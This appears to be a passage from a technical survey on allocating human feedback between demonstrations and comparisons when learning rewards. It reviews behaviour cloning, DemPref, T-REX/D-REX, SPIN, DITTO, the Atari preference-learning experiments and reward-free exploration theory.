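A demonstration is a choice among far more options than a comparison, but it does not always carry more information. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that this depends on how often people err. They simulated people moving through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the learner had to infer the reward for each of four colours. For each kind of feedback, they calculated how much information the learner could expect to gain from its best question. When demonstrations and comparisons had the same $\beta$, demonstrations carried more information at high values, where people err less, and comparisons carried more at low values.

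A person who makes many mistakes demonstrates a nearly random option, and most options reveal little about what the person wants. With a comparison, the learner chooses both options, so it can pick two that differ sharply.

Ghosal and colleagues also constructed a case in which comparisons outperform demonstrations at every error rate. In a version with illustrative numbers, a robot has to learn whether a person wants it to pass on the left or the right of a room. On each side, one route runs along the wall and ten milder routes run nearer the centre. The wall route is worth 2 on the side the person wants and −2 on the other, while the mild routes are worth 1 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, the person demonstrates a mild route 80% of the time because there are so many of them. A demonstration then carries 0.55 bits on average, while a comparison of the two wall routes carries 0.87 bits.

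Comparisons can lose this advantage when the learner doesn't know which aspect of the behaviour matters. If the person might care about any of 50 aspects, most comparisons of a single aspect will test an irrelevant one, while a demonstration will tend to show the one the person cares about.

These results are based on information per question and do not account for the time each answer takes, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons are usually quicker, so they would be the better choice in more cases if time were counted. But the calculation assumes that the learner asks the best possible comparison, and randomly chosen pairs would give less information.

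People also make errors at different rates when giving demonstrations and comparisons. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls slippery, which made demonstrating difficult, but the participants still answered comparisons almost perfectly. Similarly, someone who misjudges how the environment will respond to their actions will plan poor demonstrations but can still tell which of two finished runs went better.

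A budget-holder can estimate $\beta$ by asking people to pursue a goal already given to the learner, then finding the value that best explains what they do. The simulations used four known goals with five pieces of feedback for each. In one simulation, where the demonstrators were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments, estimating $\beta$ instead of assuming it was 1 cut the learned policy's regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is no better than random behaviour. Estimating $\beta$ didn't help when demonstrators were too optimistic about what would happen. If nobody can estimate $\beta$, a low guess is safer than a high one, because a high guess makes the learner treat people's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

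### The limits of imitation

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. It does not need a reward. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same idea to text.

Cloning requires someone who can perform the task. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that people often give robots poor demonstrations because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to coordinate, and people's attention and planning are limited. It would be very hard to steer the one-legged robot from the 2017 experiments through a backflip by hand, but the researchers could easily tell a good backflip from a bad one.

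The demonstrator's skill also tends to limit the result, since a policy that perfectly copies a mediocre driver drives no better than that driver. Inferring a reward from the demonstrations and training a policy on it can raise this limit. Under the noisy-choice model, some of the driver's actions can be mistakes, so the trained policy doesn't have to repeat them.

A third problem is that small errors can compound. Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, and each mistake takes it into a situation that no demonstration covers and from which it never recovers. If each step on course earns a reward of 1, the driver loses about 5 of a possible 100 in reward on a 100-step drive, but about 370 of a possible 1,000 on a 1,000-step drive, which is about 75 times as much. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the episode's length, even in an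 environment with only three states.

One remedy is DAgger, in which the learner chooses the actions and the expert says what they would have done at each step. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If recovery is possible, the upper bound on its loss grows only linearly with the length of the episode. However, the expert has to keep answering throughout training.

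Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that cloning is inherently this sensitive to episode length. They consider how often a policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, whereas older analyses bound the error rate at a typical step and then work out how the errors accumulate. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert in 10% of episodes. Each demonstration has a 10% chance of contradicting it, so its chance of matching all 50 demonstrations in a set of 50 is about 0.5%, whether the episodes last 100 steps or 10,000.

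In general, with $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the expected loss is at most about

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals the number of steps, and the bound grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. The proof covers cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's recorded actions a low probability. Supervised fine-tuning already uses this loss.

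The result depends on assumptions that people often violate:

- The candidate policies must include one that matches the expert exactly. A human driver who reacts to a sound that the car's sensors don't record breaks this condition.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary randomly, growth with the square of the length is unavoidable in the worst case, although it disappears under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.
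- The policy must use shared parameters for all steps. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the square returns.

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the loss relative to total reward didn't grow with episode length. The experts in those tests were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which behave more consistently than people. Foster and colleagues also accept that cloning is probably unstable in some practical settings, and that current theory is too coarse to explain when. So a long task isn't reason enough to avoid demonstrations, but anyone who clones a person's behavior should test the policy on full-length episodes.

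### Experiments that split one budget

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this choice directly on language models by dividing budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples between supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and DPO on comparisons. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget. The four tasks were summarising posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. The main tests used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the whole study included more than 1,000 training runs.

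With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, the best share of comparisons rose. On summarising, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%, so choosing a good split helped about as much as quadrupling the budget. In maths, though, the best split was only modestly better than using demonstrations alone.

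Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in maths. Moving 10% or less of the budget into demonstrations raised scores on analytical tests by 15–20%. The researchers checked 50 maths answers by hand to find out why. Before any fine-tuning, the model often gave answers with no working. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, which makes it hard for the model to learn to write out its steps. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the model wrote longer answers, but many rambled. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it followed the required format and its answers were about as long as those in the training data.

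These splits count examples, and the split of the money can be very different. If a demonstration costs five times as much as a comparison, a 25% share of the examples takes 62.5% of the money. Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. They concluded that at most prices, the budget should go mainly to comparisons after some initial demonstrations. Spending heavily on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

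The experiments provide less evidence about human effort than their size suggests. GPT-4o wrote the maths demonstrations and scored the responses used to make the maths comparisons. The helpfulness demonstrations were the highest-rated responses from existing datasets, so they already relied on human judgments. All the comparisons existed before training began, so the results leave out the benefit of judging the current policy's own responses and may understate how well comparisons can work. The models were also small, and a stronger starting model may need fewer demonstrations.

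Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derived an allocation rule for a related problem. They want to estimate a statistic, such as how strongly hedging words go with politeness in online requests. Two AI models guess each request's politeness score. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price $\rho$, a person supplies the true score. The best plan includes some comparisons if

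$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

Here $e_3$ measures how much information the AI guesses alone give about the statistic, $e_2$ how much they give together with a comparison, and $e_1$ how much the true score gives. If a true score adds 10 units of information and a comparison adds 2, comparisons are worth buying when a true score costs more than five times as much as a comparison.

The analysis also shows that some true scores are generally needed. If two models guess 18 and 20, a person will say that 18 is closer whether the truth is 5 or 15, so no number of such answers can correct a bias that both models share. In a test on politeness data, with true scores costing 20 to 200 times as much as comparisons, a mixture of the two gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on true scores. The test computed its comparisons from the true scores, so they contained no human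 mistakes. The method trains no policy and a true score isn't a demonstration, so the rule applies here only by analogy. Like the language-model results, it supports combining many cheap comparisons with a smaller number of direct answers.

### Ratings, corrections and rankings

People can also give feedback that falls between a comparison and a demonstration. The table gives rough estimates of effort and the most information each answer could carry.

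| Feedback | What the person does | Effort | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two runs | Low | 1 bit |
| Rating | Scores one run from 1 to 5 | Low | 2.3 bits |
| Best of four | Picks the best of four runs | Medium | 2 bits |
| Full ranking | Puts four runs in order | Medium to high | 4.6 bits |
| Correction | Pushes a robot in one of 6 directions at one of 100 moments | Medium | 9.2 bits |
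| Demonstration | Performs the task in one of 1,024 ways | High | 10 bits |

A ranking of four runs gives the results of six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits of information, because some of the results follow from others. Bıyık studies rankings, best-of-many choices and comparisons on a graded scale as forms of comparative feedback.

Ratings are harder to interpret, though they look efficient. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on how its performance compares with their expectations. People could therefore praise a run early in training and criticize the same run later, once they expect more.

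To learn from a correction, a robot has to turn a push at one moment into a whole path. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that bends the original path smoothly around the push and assumes that the person prefers the result to the paths other pushes would have produced. If all those paths end in the same place, the robot can't learn from the correction whether it should go there.

### A rule of choice

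The choice depends first on what the current policy does. If it never produces anything a judge would call a partial success, and someone can perform the task, the budget should go to demonstrations until the policy does. For a language model, a few hundred to a thousand demonstrations may be enough. After that, comparisons are usually the better choice, unless a demonstration provides more information per minute of human time. If nobody can perform the task, comparisons are the only option, and the system will need varied experience before they become useful.

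The rule may no longer favor comparisons when judging is slow. If comparing two attempts at a 16-hour agent task takes eight hours, a demonstration takes only twice as long as a comparison. It then gives more information per hour than even a perfect judge's comparisons if it carries more than two bits. Demonstrations have this advantage only while the person performs the task better than the model.

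The rule also fails when a team misjudges people's error rates. If it wrongly assumes its demonstrators are reliable, it may spend most of its money on flawed demonstrations. A trial with a known goal could have revealed the problem after a few dozen attempts.

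## Starting from demonstrations and refining with comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons fail in different ways, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Demonstrations bring a policy to the point where its behaviour is worth judging. Comparisons can then correct what the demonstrator did badly or wouldn't want copied. For example, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, a preference that recordings of their driving alone wouldn't reveal.

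### One training run with both kinds of feedback

Ibarz and colleagues joined the two in 2018, in a successor to the 2017 Atari system. The learning algorithm is dated, but developers still use the sequence:

1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes of each game.
2. The policy trains on these recordings to imitate the tester.
3. The policy plays the game, and a program cuts 500 random pairs of clips from its play, each clip 1.7 seconds long.
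4. An annotator picks the better clip in each pair, and supervised learning fits a reward model to the answers.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the reward model's scores attached.
6. The policy plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the reward model's scores. The annotator compares clips from this new play, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.

The last step repeats 500 times, with fewer new labels per round as training continues. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and others used half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

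The policy in this system is a neural network that estimates the value of each action, meaning the total expected reward after taking it. The demonstrations stay permanently in the memory from which the network trains, and an extra loss pushes the value of the tester's action at least 1 above that of every alternative. If the tester jumped, and the estimated values are 2.0 for jumping and 1.5 for waiting, the extra loss is 0.5.

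Some runs also used automatic labels. A program paired each clip from the first 500 pairs with a random demonstration clip and recorded the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 labels to the annotator's first 500. This method assumes that nearly any moment of the tester's play is better than the imitating policy's early play.

### What demonstrations added in nine games

Most of the runs used a simulated annotator that had access to the game score. In the table, the runs in both columns with comparisons used the full 6,800 labels, and the runs with demonstrations also used automatic labels.

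| Game | Tester's average score | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
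| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none. The annotator labels those pairs as ties, and the reward model learns little from them. A policy that has imitated the tester reaches more of the places where it can score points.

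In Q\*bert, a policy trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 labels per hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations were five episodes played by a tester and lasted 84 minutes. The 1,100 labels take another hour and a half, so the better policy needed less than three hours of human time. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the time needed to reach a given score. Relative to the best score achieved in each game, the lowest score with 3,400 labels, demonstrations and automatic labels was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

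Most of this benefit came from very few demonstrations. A fifth of the full set, typically a single episode, improved the results significantly, and half the set worked about as well as all of it.

The imitation loss can hold a policy back when the demonstrator plays poorly, as the tester did in Enduro. Every trained policy outscored the tester, but the loss kept pulling the policy towards the tester's actions, so more labels raised the score only in runs without demonstrations. Phasing out the loss during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A budget-holder could look for this problem by having judges compare a few clips of the demonstrator with clips of the current policy, and weaken the imitation loss once the judges start to prefer the policy's clips.

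Whether automatic labels help also depends on the demonstrator. They helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball behind it. In Private Eye, adding comparisons without automatic labels left the policy much worse than imitation alone.

In the other eight games, the combination beat imitation alone, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough in most of them. But imitation alone was weak, and in six games the final policy scored far below the tester. In five of those six, a policy trained with demonstrations and the true game score also fell short of the tester, so the main obstacle there was probably the learning algorithm rather than the feedback. Seaquest had a more specific problem because the researchers had hidden the ends of episodes and replaced them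 with a small penalty. The player controls a submarine that must surface for air, but the policy could gain more by staying underwater and shooting than it lost when its air ran out.

The combined system was also fragile. At one point the researchers blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the policy's own screens. In the games where training relied most on demonstrations, this mismatch reduced the policy's score to zero.

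### Real annotators

Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning repeated the experiment without automatic labels, using both the full schedule and half of it. Their answers worked about as well as simulated ones in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors mislabeled 5–10% of pairs. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added random mistakes to the simulated labels. At that rate, the mistakes had little effect on performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

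A larger problem was that the contractors' preferences differed from the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy sometimes let the ball drop because the ball was easy to hit after the restart.

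Contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, despite clear instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In games where points are hard to find, the policy then got stuck repeating the moves they had encouraged. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance about where to explore, probably because they show the whole route to a reward, while someone judging a 1.7-second clip has to guess where a move will lead.

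Each condition with contractors had only one run, so some of these differences could be chance. The explanations for Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge are better supported, because the researchers compared the learned rewards with the game scores and found that the two matched poorly in exactly those three games.

### Demonstrations as a prior over rewards

A physical robot can't play for 50 million steps, so it needs a method that uses less data. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed one called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features and that only the weights $w$ are unknown. For an arm reaching towards a goal, the features are the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle.

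DemPref keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. It starts from the noisy-choice model of demonstrations. If $\Phi(\xi_i)$ is the total of each feature along demonstration $\xi_i$, and all weights are equally likely beforehand, the distribution after $n$ demonstrations is

$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

This becomes the prior for the second stage, in which the learner generates pairs of runs and the person picks the better run in each pair. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every $w$ by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer. After one demonstration of reaching the goal, weights that favour avoiding it are unlikely. The demonstration gives only a rough idea of how much extra height is worth accepting to stay clear of the obstacle, but a comparison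 can test that trade-off directly.

Palan and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators on three tasks. One demonstration and 10 comparisons recovered the weights as accurately as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a reaching task with the arm, so a single demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

More demonstrations weren't always better. Three worked better than one for landing the spacecraft and in the early stages of the driving task. On the reaching task, three did worse than one, although still better than none. The researchers think this is because good demonstrations are much harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones make the learner confident about the wrong weights.

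Suppose, for example, that only two rewards are possible, and every demonstration has the same flaw, which makes it three times as likely under the wrong reward as under the right one. Starting from even odds, one demonstration moves the odds to 3 to 1 against the right reward, and three move them to 27 to 1. If each comparison has a 73% chance of favouring the right reward, it takes two or three comparisons on average to bring the odds back to even after one demonstration, and about seven after three. Flaws that differ from one demonstration to the next would partly cancel out.

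A lower rationality coefficient $\beta$ would reduce the damage, because the learner would give each demonstration less weight. The experiments seem to have used the same value on all three tasks, even though reaching was the hardest to demonstrate. Estimating $\beta$ from a trial with a known goal could show whether a second or third demonstration is worth collecting.

Palan and colleagues also got more use out of a poor demonstration by keeping it as a third option in every question. The simulated annotator ranked all three, and the top-ranked run replaced the demonstration in the next question. In the driving task, it took far more than 25 ordinary questions to match 10 of these when the demonstration was poor, and about 20 when it was good. A ranking of three runs can carry up to 2.6 bits and a comparison of two at most one, so part of the gain may come from the more informative answers.

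Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, once by giving five demonstrations by remote control and once by giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers because the two methods worked about equally well with them in simulation. The participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and said they would rather use that system again.

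Many participants found the arm hard to steer, so the robot that learned only from demonstrations performed worse. It often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test the obstacle stood closer than in training, and the robot sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. But participants didn't find DemPref any easier to use. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so they spent around 11 minutes waiting for 15 questions. At that pace, the 10 comparisons that a demonstration saves on the reaching task would take over seven minutes to generate.

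### Why demonstrations go first

Bıyık and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this order. Let $D$ be the demonstrations and $q$ the answers to all the comparisons. The information they provide about the weights is a sum of two parts:

$$I(w;\, D, q) = I(w;\, D) + I(w;\, q \mid D)$$

The demonstrations provide the same information whenever the person gives them, but how much the person's answers add depends on which questions the learner asks. A learner that has already seen the demonstrations can avoid asking about things they already show, such as whether the arm should approach the goal at all, while a learner that asks first may waste several questions on this.

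The argument is conclusive for a single question if the learner picks the most informative one, but it is weaker for a series. DemPref chooses each question without planning the ones after it, and the best next question isn't always part of the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this way of choosing questions guarantees nothing about the whole series. They therefore also tested the order in simulation, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons on four tasks, and repeated each test 100 times. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only by a small margin. Leaving it out worsened the results much more than putting it later did, especially in the first few questions.

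So a team that receives a useful demonstration halfway through a project loses little by adding it then. Order matters far more in the Atari setting, where the policy also has to explore. DemPref can compute any run to show a person, whereas a policy in Montezuma's Revenge can only show places it has already reached.

The argument also assumes that the demonstrations people give don't depend on what the learner has already learned. Sometimes an algorithm can request demonstrations for the situations where the learner is most uncertain, much as DAgger has an expert label the correct action at each step of the learner's own attempts. These requests become better targeted as the learner improves, so it makes sense to spread them throughout training.

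### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

The automatic labels in the Atari experiment came from demonstrations alone. Several methods go further and replace most or all of the human comparisons. They use different rules for ranking behaviours, and each can fail when its rule is wrong.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, repeatedly draws two demonstrations, cuts a clip of equal length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. That clip never starts earlier than the other, so a late stage of a worse demonstration is never compared with the opening of a better one. T-REX then fits a reward model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula and uses reinforcement learning to train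 a policy on the learned reward.

For most Atari games, 12 demonstrations produced 6,000 labelled pairs. These pairs contain much less human judgment than 6,000 separate human answers would. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 demonstrations, so the ranking carries at most 29 bits of information. Cutting up the demonstrations helps the reward model learn which features of the screen go with a higher rank, but it adds no information about what people want.

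The ranking is still valuable, because many different reward functions fit the demonstrations alone. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but a single strict preference rules it out. A ranking also indicates what would improve on the demonstrations. If faster runs rank higher, the reward model may give an even higher score to a run faster than any demonstration.

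T-REX relies on that extrapolation. It assumes that whatever separates a mediocre run from a bad one also separates an excellent run from a mediocre one. In seven of eight Atari games, the trained policy beat the best demonstration, and in four it more than doubled the demonstration's score. In Hero, the policy scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. In Pong, the reward model came to assign high reward to long games without a clear winner, much as the 2017 system did when it received all its labels at the start.

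Those demonstrations came from partly trained policies, which the researchers ranked by the true score. When crowdworkers compared the demonstrations instead, the majority of six answers matched the true order on only 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best player in three of five games, failing on Montezuma's Revenge and one other.

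D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), ranks runs automatically. It first clones the demonstrator, then deliberately makes the clone worse by having it take a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. A run with 25% random actions ranks above one with 50%, which ranks above one with 75%. One demonstration for each simulated robot, or 10 for each Atari game, was enough to produce 100 ranked runs. T-REX then learns a reward from these runs.

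This works only if the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. The researchers found that this was nearly always true on average. Even then, because random actions make movement jerky, the reward model could learn to reward smooth movement whether or not it achieves anything.

The D-REX policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Beam Rider, it averaged 7,220 points, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration. In Pong, it lost by 9.5 points on average, although the demonstrator had won by 3.7. Both methods also scored tens of thousands of points in Q\*bert from demonstrations that never scored above 850. The D-REX policy got its score by exploiting a known loophole in the game, so the score is poor evidence that it had learned what the demonstrator wanted. The published scores for both methods are the best of three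 training runs, so a team that trains only once should expect lower scores.

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the highest total reward any policy could get, and $J_D$ is the demonstrator's average. The largest error of the learned reward in any situation is $\epsilon_{\max}$, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a perfect run scores 100. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.05 per step, the last term is 10. The guarantee then applies only to demonstrators who score below 90, and the cutoff is lower still once $\epsilon_\Phi$ is included. Poor demonstrators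 are easier to improve on than good ones, as the Pong and Enduro results in the 2018 experiment suggested.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) adapts D-REX to run before preference learning. The noisy clone acts inside a learned model of the environment, so generating the ranked runs takes no time on a real robot. The method also ranks every human demonstration above every run of the clone. The automatic labels for Atari relied on the same assumption, which would mislead the learner wherever the clone did better than the person.

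### The same methods for text

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) applies a similar rule to written demonstrations. Its method, SPIN, has a language model answer prompts that already have human responses. Training then teaches the model to distinguish the human responses from its own earlier ones and to favour the human ones. The improved model writes new responses, and the process repeats. On a range of benchmarks, models trained this way outperformed some that had received extra human data or AI feedback.

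SPIN assumes that the human response is always better than the model's. The paper proves that training converges only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the human ones, so the quality of the human data limits how good the model can get. Once the model writes better than the people who supplied the demonstrations, SPIN labels the worse response as better. The same problem arose in Enduro, and it becomes more likely as models improve.

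DITTO, from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), teaches a model one person's way of writing by treating that person's own texts as better than anything the model produces for the same task. The main experiments used seven demonstrations per author. Compared with training on one demonstration, the normalised win rate was 5 percentage points higher with two, 11.9 higher with three and 15.4 higher with all seven. The second and third demonstrations therefore accounted for over three-quarters of the gain.

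The rule is safer here than in SPIN because the goal is to match a particular author, whose texts are correct almost by definition. It can still fail if the few samples are unrepresentative. For example, someone who supplies seven formal emails may not want every message to sound formal.

The standard training sequence for language models has the same design as the Atari protocol, with supervised fine-tuning as the imitation step. Training on comparisons usually penalises the model for moving far from its fine-tuned starting point, much like the pull towards the demonstrations in the Atari protocol. This penalty protects skills learned from good demonstrations but holds the model back if the demonstrations were poor.

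How much fine-tuning has to come first depends on what the model can already do. For the small models that Raghavendra and colleagues tested in 2025, fine-tuning on a tenth of the examples or less made a large difference. A team can also use the responses that judges preferred in the comparisons as demonstrations for fine-tuning, as Banerjee and colleagues did in 2026. That step didn't protect their summarising model when the whole dataset held only 230 comparisons.

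The Atari, robot and DITTO results all suggest collecting demonstrations in very small batches. One episode, one run of the arm or three pieces of writing gave most of the benefit, and on the reaching task the next two demonstrations made performance worse. Before collecting comparisons from people, a team can pair the demonstrations it has with the policy's own early attempts, which takes no human time. A few dozen human judgments of those pairs would show whether the demonstrations are better than the attempts.

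## Gathering experience that needs no human labels

A policy can practise without anyone watching. In a simulator, practice takes only computing time, so a system can gather far more experience than people could judge. This experience contains no information about what people want, but it can make each human judgment more useful.

Suppose a team wants a four-legged robot to wave one front leg. An untrained robot only twitches on the ground, so a judge comparing two clips of it has no reason to prefer either. If the robot has already practised standing, rolling and lifting its legs, some pairs will include one clip that is closer to a wave. Recordings of this practice also show what each motor command does, so the system can learn how its body works without human answers. A neural network trained on the recordings can describe each moment with a few hundred numbers. If the goal is a simple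 function of those numbers, the judges' answers only have to determine their weights.

### Exploring for every possible reward

The theory of reward-free exploration, in which the reward function arrives only after the system has finished recording, deals with how the environment works. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) states the usual standard of success. After enough episodes of exploration, the policy $\pi$ that the system computes from its recordings must satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

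$$V^*(r) - V^\pi(r) \le \epsilon$$

for any reward function $r$ in the class considered. Here $V^*(r)$ is the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn under $r$, and $V^\pi(r)$ is what the computed policy earns. Jin and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the reward after the exploration is over.

To meet this standard, the system has to visit every "significant" state many times, meaning every state that some policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. If no policy can reach a room more than once in 10,000 episodes, a reward of 1 for entering it adds at most 0.0001 to the expected total, so the system can ignore the room. The algorithm finds policies that together visit each significant state at a rate proportional to the highest rate any policy could achieve. An ordinary planning method can then compute a policy for each reward.

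The abstract of their conference talk, *Reward-Free Exploration for RL* (2020), gives the number of episodes this takes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{S^2 A \cdot \text{poly}(H)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\text{poly}(H)$ is a fixed power of $H$. In the worst case, no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$. If the system knew the reward in advance, the number would grow with $S$ instead of $S^2$.

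The extra factor of $S$ comes from the way sampling errors add up. Suppose the system takes the same action 10,000 times, and each time one of 100 equally likely states follows. If 50 of those states are chosen in advance to give a reward, the system's estimate of the chance of earning it will typically be off by 0.5 percentage points, because most of the errors cancel. If an adversary instead looks at the recordings and rewards exactly the states that came up more often than expected, the errors all go in the same direction, and the estimate is about 4 percentage points too high. Reducing this error to 0.5 points takes about 60 times as many recordings, and that multiple grows in proportion to the number of states.

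The lower bound is large even for small problems. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, episodes of 20 steps and an allowed shortfall of 1 from a maximum total reward of 20, the formula gives 16 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. A simulator could run them, but a robot that takes ten seconds per episode would need about five years. Real tasks are usually easier than this worst case, since a step on a grid leads to only a few neighbouring squares and people don't choose goals to exploit sampling errors.

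Most interesting environments have too many states to list, so *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes each state by a set of features. During exploration, its algorithm gives the policy an artificial reward that is high where the recordings leave the most uncertainty. Many practical methods also use an artificial reward to drive exploration.

This theory treats learning the reward as the easy part. Jin and colleagues point out that a system that observes the reward wherever it goes will have visited every significant state often enough to learn the reward there. But when the reward has to come from human judges, learning it is usually the most expensive part.

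### Collecting pairs worth labelling

Zhan and colleagues change the aim of exploration from serving every reward to collecting pairs of trajectories that are worth a person's time. Their algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. It first learns a model of the environment, then uses the model to predict the average feature totals $\phi(\pi)$ that each policy $\pi$ would produce. It picks the two policies with the largest value of

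$$\big(\phi(\pi^0) - \phi(\pi^1)\big)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(\phi(\pi^0) - \phi(\pi^1)\big)$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how the pairs chosen so far differ. The value is large when two policies differ in a way that earlier pairs didn't cover. The algorithm adds the new pair to $\Sigma$ and repeats.

The delivery robot's reward depends on its speed and on how close it passes to people. Suppose $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix and the policies in the first pair differ by 10 in speed but not in closeness. A second pair like this would score only $100/101$, or 0.99, while a pair that differs only in closeness, by 5, would score 25. The algorithm therefore picks the pair that differs in closeness, although it has received no labels showing that closeness matters. It can choose every pair before anyone labels one, so many people can label the pairs at once without waiting for the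 robot.

Leaving out logarithms, the episode length and the sizes of the features and weights, the algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2} \text{ human labels} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2} \text{ pairs of trajectories}$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the lowest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. The number of states affects only the second figure, so the extra experience requires no extra labels. An earlier algorithm, which asked for labels while it explored, needed a label for every pair. With 100 states, four actions, 10 features and total rewards of at most 1, the new algorithm needs about 150 times fewer labels than the earlier one.

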